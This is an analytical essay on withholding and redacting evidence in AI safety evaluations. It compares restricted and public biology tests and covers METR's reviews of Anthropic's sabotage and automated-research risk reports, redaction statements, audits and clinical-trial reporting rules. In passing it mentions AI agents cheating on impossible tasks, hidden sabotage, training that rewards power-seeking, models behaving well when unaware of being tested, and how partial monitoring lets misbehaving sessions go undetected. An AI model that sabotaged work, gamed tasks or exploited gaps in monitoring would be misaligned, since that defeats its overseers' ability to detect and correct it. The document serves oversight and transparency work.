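Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination, but fewer people can then find its mistakes. BioTIER and WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge, show how much difference secrecy makes. WMDP-Bio's designers wrote questions that indicate whether a model has dangerous knowledge without containing that knowledge, so they could publish them.

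| What a sceptic wants to check | BioTIER (restricted) | WMDP-Bio (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Size and type of test | The paper describes 542 prompts, of which models should refuse 398 and answer 144 | Anyone can count and read the questions |
| Quality of the questions | The paper describes 15 expert writers and three rounds of review, and gives some examples | Anyone can check every question and answer |
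| Scoring | The paper describes a vote by three judge models | Anyone can compare a model's choice with the answer key |
| A model's score | Only approved applicants can repeat the test | Anyone with access to the model can repeat it |
| Contamination | SecureBio has a held-out set, though developers can get the main one | Any model trained since March 2024 may have seen the questions |

Outsiders have found a serious flaw in WMDP-Bio. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, gave three models the answer options without the questions. The models chose correctly 50–55% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if each had guessed independently. The options must have given many answers away. Contamination doesn't easily explain the scores, because the best-scoring model's reported training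 cut-off predates the test's release.

O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and published results for the other 868. One of their models scored 53% on the full test but 43% on the remaining questions, which were harder. Nobody could have discovered this difference from even a thorough description of the test.

BioTIER can't have the same flaw, since its prompts have no answer options, but some of its "dangerous" prompts might be harmless, which would make a helpful model look unsafe. Marshall and colleagues accept that their classification involves subjective judgment. They will share their data on reasonable request with organisations that have a track record in AI safety research. This rule could exclude a capable biologist who is new to the field and doubts its claims.

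The funding statement doesn't help such a sceptic much. It names two philanthropic funders but says only that "several AI firms" helped to cover the development costs. Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the prompts, analysis or manuscript, and they declare no conflict of interest. Naming the firms would pose no hazard, and without their names a reader can't tell whether any of the ten developers whose models were tested helped to pay for the test.

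### Hazard as an excuse

A developer with weak evidence could withhold its test questions by claiming they are too dangerous to publish. If the questions were far too hard, a dangerous model would get a low score and look harmless, and outsiders would have no way to find out. A campaign group could also withhold questions to hide that its alarming score came from a weak test. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years, and that the tobacco industry used flawed research to promote smoking as safe. Neither had a genuine security reason for secrecy, but AI developers often do, so it is harder to recognise when they are using security as an excuse.

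One good reply is that most of what readers need isn't hazardous. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. Printing those scores would not have helped anyone make a weapon. If a report omits harmless details as well as dangerous ones, hazard can't fully explain the omissions. But even a report that includes every harmless detail could rest on questions as flawed as WMDP-Bio's.

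Redacted examples help with that problem, and Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one example carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole test. OpenAI published redacted material in its 2024 biology study. But a developer can pick its best question and call it typical, so an outsider should choose the example at random.

Outside inspection is the strongest answer to doubts about withheld evidence, provided that the inspectors report their findings themselves. In one of STREAM's sample answers, an invented developer cites 12 unreported threat scenarios as important evidence that its model did not need a higher risk rating. The developer withholds the details as hazardous and says that government experts confirmed the rating. Readers get only the developer's summary of the experts' opinion, and a company with weak evidence would provide the same thing.

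The inspector should write its own statement, describing what it saw, who chose the sample, whether it disagreed with anything, and whether it needs the developer's permission for its next test. It can check a random sample instead of reading everything. If it checks 60 random questions and finds no faults, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the questions are faulty.

Preventing contamination is a weaker reason for withholding test questions because it applies only while the test is in use. An evaluator can publish a hash of the question file now, then release the file when it retires the test. If a developer says it is withholding questions only to prevent contamination but won't say when it will release them, readers have good reason to doubt the explanation.

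## Withholding company secrets and reporting redactions

Corvane also wants cuts in Tarnwick's report because its competitors will read it. Trade secrets are in one respect harder to handle than hazardous details, because most people who could assess a secret training method work for other developers and would want to use it. With a dangerous answer, a developer can consult government biologists, who can assess it and have no use for it.

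### What depends on the secrets

Developers usually treat six kinds of material as proprietary, and a safety claim can depend on any of them.

| Secret | A claim that may depend on it |
|---|---|
| Training methods | Training did not reward the model for seeking power or hiding mistakes |
| Unreleased models | The company's most capable model is safe, even if only its staff can use it |
| Raw reasoning text | The model behaved well without realising that it was taking a test |
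| Internal usage figures | AI is not yet speeding up the company's research dangerously |
| Security arrangements | Nobody could steal the model, and it could not copy itself elsewhere |
| Customer data | Few people have misused the model since its release |

A single figure can determine whether such a claim is convincing. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. If the 10% means one session in ten, chosen at random, a model that misbehaved in five sessions would have a 59% chance of going undetected, even if the monitor never made a mistake. Someone who knew only that Anthropic "monitors its agents" would probably imagine something more thorough.

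Readers know least about unreleased models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report refers to one only as "Model 2". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) could only guess whether it was a specialised internal tool or was too dangerous to release.

### How much secrecy is justified

Keeping some secrets protects the public as well as the company. Anthropic said it cut material from METR's November report on Anthropic's research speed to avoid speeding up other developers. If AI is advancing too fast for anyone to control it safely, publishing ways to speed up research would make the problem worse. This is the best argument for secrecy, because it would hold even if Anthropic had no profits to protect.

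Secrets can also leak through evaluators. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that attackers probed its public systems in May and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. However, Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file. The risk of leaks is therefore a better argument for controlling access than for refusing it.

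Secrecy may also make internal documents franker, since staff who expected to see every doubt in the newspapers might stop writing their doubts down.

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator was incompetent or too friendly to the company. She concedes that perfect openness is impossible, and that METR did not publish its own prompts or code from that investigation.

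Cotra also points out that companies learn about each other's work mainly from publications, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Researchers at AI companies read competitors' reports for practical help with training and monitoring, but usually find too little detail. Redactions may make the public safer when they stop a competitor from copying a faster training method, but they probably make the public less safe when they stop it from copying a better monitor.

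Secrecy is easier to justify for methods than for results. A competitor could copy Anthropic's training methods but could do very little with its staff's survey answers. METR found that the survey mattered more than the training methods to one of Anthropic's safety claims.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It gave METR the full text, including five passages that it cut from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the cuts on four criteria: what kind of material they removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

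Anthropic had labelled four cuts as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR mostly agreed, but found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and that the public safety cut also protected operational security. METR thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself. It judged that publishing any of the five cuts would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The cut material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

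Anthropic's private answers to METR's questions mattered more. METR asked about more than two dozen points, and several answers changed its findings.

| What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on METR's review |
|---|---|
| How Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training | METR would not take much reassurance from the older model's good behaviour |
| More results from a scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking, which had failed to run on 4% of tasks | METR downgraded an objection from significant to minor |
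| Why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research | METR dropped an objection |
| That agents generally mentioned their cheating in their reasoning when given impossible tasks | METR dropped an objection |
| That a test of hidden sabotage had flaws and probably overstated the model's ability | METR worried slightly less about that result and slightly more about Anthropic's other experiments |

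Three of the five answers supported Anthropic's case, so publishing them might have persuaded more readers. The last answer is more troubling, because anyone who read only Anthropic's report would have accepted the sabotage score as reported. Readers can see where a passage has been blacked out, but nothing marks a fact that the company never included. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave such facts out.

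In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was also very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that there were no marked redactions, but that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. At first, three thought this likely and two thought it already possible. After contacting these five again, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

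One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had itself written in March that all five changed their answers, even though it had read every redacted passage by then. It learned of the missing answer only when Anthropic sent more details about the survey. METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue in its original review, then removed the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It advises readers to use the original review.

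A bigger flaw in the survey was that the lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 1%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of ability. None of this was a trade secret, and METR published it without redactions by Anthropic.

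METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The private evidence helped, but METR also needed its own test results and the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Secrecy matters most for models that only the company's staff have used, because readers can't check much of this evidence for themselves, as they can for Opus 4.6.

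METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any of it, but cut nothing. They also state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so the lack of redactions doesn't mean that they saw all the evidence.

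METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with access to the private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote about its research speed in the public and private versions. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would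 have been more informative.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the company's doubt. It is hard to see how a competitor could have used that doubt to train a better model. Anthropic deserves some credit, because it had the right to cut any non-public information from METR's review but left this comparison in.

### Writing the redaction statement

A redaction statement describes what kind of material is missing from a report, who wanted it removed, and whether it matters to the conclusions. In a risk report, Anthropic says it cut text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. It says that technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the missing text, and that it will ask reviewers whether the cuts are appropriate. This is a good start, but readers also need to know which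 conclusions would be weaker without the removed text.

The evaluator should write the statement on redactions, because the company can't be neutral about its own cuts. The statement should begin with the company's powers, including any veto, then give the number of cuts and the subject and reason for each. It should also list evidence that the evaluator used but left out of the report, and evidence that it requested but did not get. Without those last two items, a statement on the May review could truthfully have reported only that there were no redactions.

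Suppose Tarnwick reviews Corvane's claim that Corvane 5 would not sabotage the company's own monitoring. Its statement might read:

> Corvane could cut trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker, but it could not block this report. It asked for seven cuts and we made six, each marked in the text with its length and reason. Four concern training methods, one concerns security and one identifies a customer. We refused to remove the fact that Corvane's monitor was off for nine days in August, because none of the agreed grounds covered it. We conclude that sabotage is unlikely, but this conclusion depends heavily on the second cut training passage, and without it we would call the question open. The cut security passage makes Corvane's precautions look somewhat weaker than the published text does. The other four cuts do not affect our conclusions. We also relied on interviews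 with five engineers, which we summarise but do not quote. We asked for the raw answers to Corvane's staff survey and received only a summary, so we gave the survey no weight. Corvane will reconsider the training cuts when it withdraws Corvane 5.

The second paragraph is the most useful, because a sceptic who distrusts Tarnwick's reading of the withheld passage can treat the question as open. Tarnwick also discloses that the security redaction makes Corvane look better, which readers couldn't have guessed from a label such as "security".

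Sometimes even describing a redaction would reveal the secret. METR reports this problem with some of the redactions in its November report on research speed. An evaluator can still disclose that there is a redaction it cannot describe and whether any conclusion depends on the redacted material.

### Redaction rules in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

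Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards, but the summary of a model report must still describe, in general terms, the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The European Commission's AI Office gets the full report, except for any cuts that national security laws require. Companies must also keep detailed records of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release.

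SB 53 is more useful to ordinary readers, who can see that something was withheld and why, while the EU code is more useful to the regulator, who can read the withheld material. "Sensitive commercial information" also sounds broader than "trade secrets", though trade secrets can include business information as well as inventions.

Neither rule requires a company to state whether its conclusion depends on the material it removed. The rules also would not have exposed Anthropic's survey mistake, which was an inaccurate summary rather than a removal.

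### Supporting a claim without publishing the evidence

When a company has good reason to keep evidence secret, someone else can examine it on the public's behalf. The three main ways of doing this differ in whom readers have to trust.

| Method | Who examines the evidence | Whom the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A specialist firm or nonprofit | The auditor's competence and independence, and the company to show it everything relevant |
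| Controlled-access archive | Any researcher the archive approves | The archive to choose applicants fairly, and the company to deposit complete records |
| Work on the company's premises | A few evaluators using the company's systems | The evaluators' judgment, the company's data and its restraint in making cuts |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with secure access to private information check companies' safety claims and practices. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Several authors could benefit from more demand for audits because they work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies.

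The proposal has four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, so for now readers of an audit also have to trust the company.

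Cotra objects that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and argues that evaluators should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. For example, an auditor could have confirmed every answer in Anthropic's survey, and the answers would still have been weak evidence about the risk. Audits work better for precise facts, such as whether a monitor was running on a given day.

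A second model comes from medicine. In Yale University's Open Data Access project, companies such as Johnson & Johnson let Yale decide who may use their clinical trial data. Researchers whose proposals Yale approves analyse patients' records on a secure system without downloading them. A similar archive for AI could hold transcripts, reasoning text, survey answers and monitoring logs. Its main advantage over an audit is that several teams with different interests could study the same records, so readers would not have to rely on one evaluator's interpretation.

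Such an archive would not work for every secret. Yale can protect patients by removing their names, but a record of a training method is useless if the method itself is removed. Companies could deposit some sensitive records after a delay, since details of a model lose commercial value as newer models replace it. However, the records would then arrive too late to inform decisions about the model's release.

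Evaluators who work on a company's premises can see its current secrets. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR team workspace and company equipment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study of research speed that followed from this kind of access. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use.

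METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measure, an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

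Readers can see this range, but not most of the evidence that led METR to settle on two. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff on the project shared the final judgment, which implies that some did not. Even readers who are sure of METR's honesty therefore have to trust the majority's judgment over the minority's.

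Under METR's confidentiality rules, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone at METR refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". These rules protect the developer's secrets, but they mean that even METR's other staff may be unable to check the evaluation for mistakes. A company that wants outsiders to believe a disputed estimate could let a second organisation, preferably one with different funders and different views on regulation, examine the same evidence and publish its own estimate.

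## Making the practices binding

Tarnwick and Corvane follow these practices because they agreed to. A real developer could refuse, and so could a campaign group that disliked its results. Medical research also relied on goodwill until editors, funders and lawmakers made registration and reporting a condition of things researchers wanted, such as publication and funding.

### Why clinical researchers register and report

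The medical editors' 2005 rule affected anyone who wanted a paper in a leading journal. It was easy to enforce, because an editor can look for a registration number in a minute. But the editors had no power over a company that preferred not to publish, which could register a trial, get a bad result and never submit a paper. In 2007 Congress tried to fix this by requiring sponsors of many trials to post their results on the public register. Funders followed, and *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* lists a 2016 policy of the National Institutes of Health for the trials it pays for.

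The US rules allow registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, later than the editors allow. An AI researcher could run an evaluation hundreds of times in 21 days, so a similar rule for AI would have to require registration before the first run.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the inclusion of women in drug trials. It attributes the change to new venues, funding and mandates, including a 1993 FDA guideline, rather than to goodwill alone. That is probably right, though goodwill presumably helped to produce the guideline.

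### A law with little enforcement

The rules that clarified which trials the 2007 law covered took effect only in 2017, and the first trials under them had to report in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results within the one-year deadline for 40.9% of them, and at any time for 63.8%. The other 1,523 trials had no results on the register, though some of their results may have appeared in journals, which the study did not check.

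DeVito and colleagues attribute this largely to a lack of enforcement. They estimate that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but found no record that it had imposed any. An FDA official told them that the agency's goal was "voluntary compliance".

Some sponsors complied much better than others without being fined, so fines can't be the whole explanation. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and about twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Large sponsors probably have staff who know the rules and track deadlines. But the US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate of any group, at 31.4%, so money and experience don't guarantee compliance.

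The deadline had some effect even without fines, as sponsors posted many more results when it approached. Reporting can be much rarer where there is only a guideline. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that by October 2020 the universities had posted results on that registry for only about 10% of the trials it examined. Just 1.6% met the World Health Organization's best practice. The American law covered almost none of the unreported trials. The gap between 10% and 64% is only a rough guide to what the law achieved, though, because the universities may have reported results elsewhere and differ from American sponsors in other ways.

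The FDA has since done more, reminding more than 2,200 companies and researchers in 2026 of their duty to report results. According to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, 29.6% of the trials the agency analysed lacked results. This is lower than the 36% in the earlier study, but the FDA did not disclose which period it examined, so the two figures may not be comparable.

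The FDA still rarely takes formal action over unreported trial results. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013, or about 18 a year, and eight formal notices since 2021. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (Russo, 2026) reports two letters sent in October. Offenders could also face FDA fines and lose federal grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. But when campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency refused and agreed only to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

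### What AI evaluators report now

The broadest count of reporting in AI is in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which presents software that gathers published test results from leaderboards, developers and other sources and shows readers which details are missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

The field for a link to a preregistration is empty for all 635 benchmarks, probably because the software doesn't collect these links. The only other field that the paper lists as completely empty records whether a benchmark is still maintained, and the software doesn't fill that field automatically. Reuel and colleagues also say that they leave commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems. Some AI evaluators do preregister, as Gringras did for his tests of scaffolds, but nobody yet has a reliable figure for how often this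 happens.

The documentation figure should also be read with care. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected information, or three fields out of 28. But the project had matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to the automatically written descriptions that supply much of this information. The median may be low partly because designers of the other 424 published details that the software had not collected.

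The figures for test settings are more informative because they compare developers with outsiders. Both had published results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the limit on answer length, and the developers' records contained none. The software may have missed settings in a long technical report, but a reader relying on the same public records would have missed them too.

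Only 1.8% of all combinations had results from more than one party. Safety benchmarks did better than most in one respect, since developer-only results made up 0.8% of their total, compared with 15.1% for tests of AI agents. However, a count of public benchmarks can't show how often developers run private safety tests.

Koyejo, who co-wrote the paper, discloses funding from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others. The paper's least flattering comparison concerns developers, so there is no obvious sign that this funding softened the paper.

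The project does not grade anyone. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* states that it never fills a gap with an estimate, and that "Silence about a safety benchmark is itself information." DeVito and colleagues tried something similar in medicine with a public website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. They had described the site by 2018, but the share of trials reported on time did not improve between July 2018 and September 2019. That result is not encouraging, though publicity may work better on AI developers, which are few and well known.

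### Guidance issued in 2026

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a best-practice document that builds on the NIST draft and has official backing. In it, the network asks evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. That record would expose many of the hidden repeats that can make a score misleading.

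But the document covers only automated tests, mainly of what models can do. It leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, trials with human participants and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it would not cover Palisade's shutdown experiment or the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. It is also only advice, though it mentions one firmer rule in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

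AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a second effort, by a group called Evals-Consensus, which consulted the public and used the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and see each other's answers between rounds. The resulting guidance covers how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, and people and organisations around the world have signed a statement supporting it. Agreement among experts makes it easier for a conference or funder to adopt a rule without writing its own, but it doesn't commit anyone who chooses not to sign.

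### Who could require more

| Who | What they can withhold | Whom they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | Acceptance of a paper | Anyone who publishes elsewhere |
| Funders | A grant, or its last instalment | Developers that pay for their own research |
| Third-party evaluators | Their name and findings | Developers that use another evaluator, or none |
| Governments | Contracts or access to a market | Developers outside their jurisdiction |
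| Developers | Approval to release their own model | Other developers |

Conferences already have some rules to build on. In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to disclose funding and competing interests and to complete a checklist covering matters such as code, settings and statistical uncertainty. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason. The checklist did not ask about preregistration, and authors left the funding disclosure out of the version reviewers read because reviewing was anonymous. Bosten and Kleinberg found that some language-processing conferences ask for less. O'Connor and Callender's open letter shows that authors can ask for such rules themselves.

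A conference that wanted to go further could adopt something like this:

> A paper that reports an evaluation must give the exact model version and the test dates. Authors may call a result confirmatory only if they link to a plan registered before the first test run and list every change from it, writing "none" if there were no changes. We welcome unregistered work labelled as exploratory. Every submission needs an interest statement, which the chairs will read but the reviewers will not. After acceptance, the chairs will check a random tenth of registered papers against their plans and publish the findings alongside each paper.

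Suppose the conference accepts 400 registered papers. The COMPare team spent one to seven hours on each trial. At that rate, checking 40 papers would take 40 to 280 hours, and checking all 400 could take 2,800. If 80 of the 400 contained undeclared changes, the chairs would catch about eight by checking 40. The other 72 would go undetected, but their authors could not have known that in advance, and readers would have a rough estimate of how common undeclared changes were. Publishing each comparison also avoids relying on journal editors to print correction letters, since editors published fewer than half of the letters from COMPare.

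Funders can enforce a rule more easily than the FDA can, because they don't have to bring a case against anyone. A foundation could withhold the last tenth of a grant until the evaluator had posted its plan, results and data. This would work best on nonprofits that depend on grants and would have little effect on a developer with its own research budget.

An evaluator can let developers cite its work only if they accept certain terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report describe the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. An evaluator could require any system card that mentions its findings to link to such a description. An evaluator acting alone might lose the work to a less demanding competitor. If METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes all asked for the same terms,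 a developer would find it harder to cite a respected evaluator without accepting them.

Governments have the strongest powers. California and the EU already regulate what developers may cut from their safety documents, and a government that buys AI systems could use its contracts to set similar conditions for evaluations without passing a law.

A developer can also bind itself, for instance by refusing to release a model until its staff have posted the plan and result of every threshold test. Such a policy could take effect immediately, and it would cover private tests that nobody else can reach. But the company could change it just as quickly, perhaps when a bad result threatens a release. The policy would be more convincing if an outside evaluator held the plans and could announce any whose results the company failed to report.

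### What the requirements cost

Developers usually object that the requirements would cause delays. A week matters to a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks, and a rule that kept a safer model off the market could even do harm. The requirements differ greatly in how much time they would add. The times below are rough estimates, except the one for METR's study of Anthropic.

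| Requirement | Extra work | Delay to a release |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, test dates and settings | Minutes, if the software logs them | None |
| Interest statement | A few hours the first time, less after that | None |
| Registered plan | A day or two for a short plan | None, if staff register it while the model is still in training |
| Code and transcripts | Days or weeks, mostly spent checking for hazards and personal data | None, if the deadline falls after the release |
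| Outside review of private evidence | Weeks or months; METR's study took the equivalent of two and a half staff eleven weeks | Possible, unless the review starts early or follows the release |

The first two requirements take so little time that delay is a poor reason to refuse them. Medical reporting rules also allow for commercial timing. Sponsors can get a certificate that postpones reporting for a product the FDA hasn't yet approved, and DeVito and colleagues excluded 666 trials for that reason. An AI developer could similarly register a plan under embargo and make it public when the model is released.

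The burden on small groups is a more serious problem. A developer can hire someone to fill in forms, while a nonprofit with three researchers has to take time away from research. The medical figures support this worry, since the sponsors with the fewest trials had by far the worst record. Evaluators also face a confusing choice of forms. Reuel and colleagues compare their project with 15 earlier tools and standards, and they warn that new forms filled in by hand duplicate work and have rarely been widely adopted.

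Their answer is to collect the information automatically from what evaluators have already published. This works for settings, but software can't find interests or plans that nobody wrote down. Agreeing on one short form would help more with those. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standard evaluations across countries could reduce costs and help new companies enter the market. A rule could also exempt exploratory work from registration, as Vaccaro's proposal does, and funders could pay for the time data release takes.

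Small groups can also save effort by running fewer tests. France's AI evaluation institute, in advice summarised by UK AISI, recommends first establishing what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. The decision and the results that would change it can also form the start of the group's preregistration plan.

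Critics of checklists worry that authors will tick the boxes without changing anything. COMPare is good evidence for this, since most of its trials had undeclared discrepancies even though the journals endorsed a reporting standard. Evaluation Cards has the same weakness, because its completeness score measures whether information is present, not its quality. The best defence is to ask for something a stranger can check, such as a link to a dated plan and a list of changes, rather than a yes-or-no answer about preregistration. Random checks then give authors a reason to make the plan and list accurate.

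These practices don't bind a company that posts a system card on its own site, where no editor can reject it. Conferences and funders can do little about that. Evaluators have some influence, because outside testing makes a system card more credible, but a developer can do without it. The FDA's power doesn't depend on where a drug company publishes, because the agency can keep the drug off the market. To have the same power over AI developers, a government would have to attach its rules to the sale or use of the model instead of the publication of a paper. The FDA's record on late trial results suggests that the government would also have to pay people to check compliance and be willing to impose fines.
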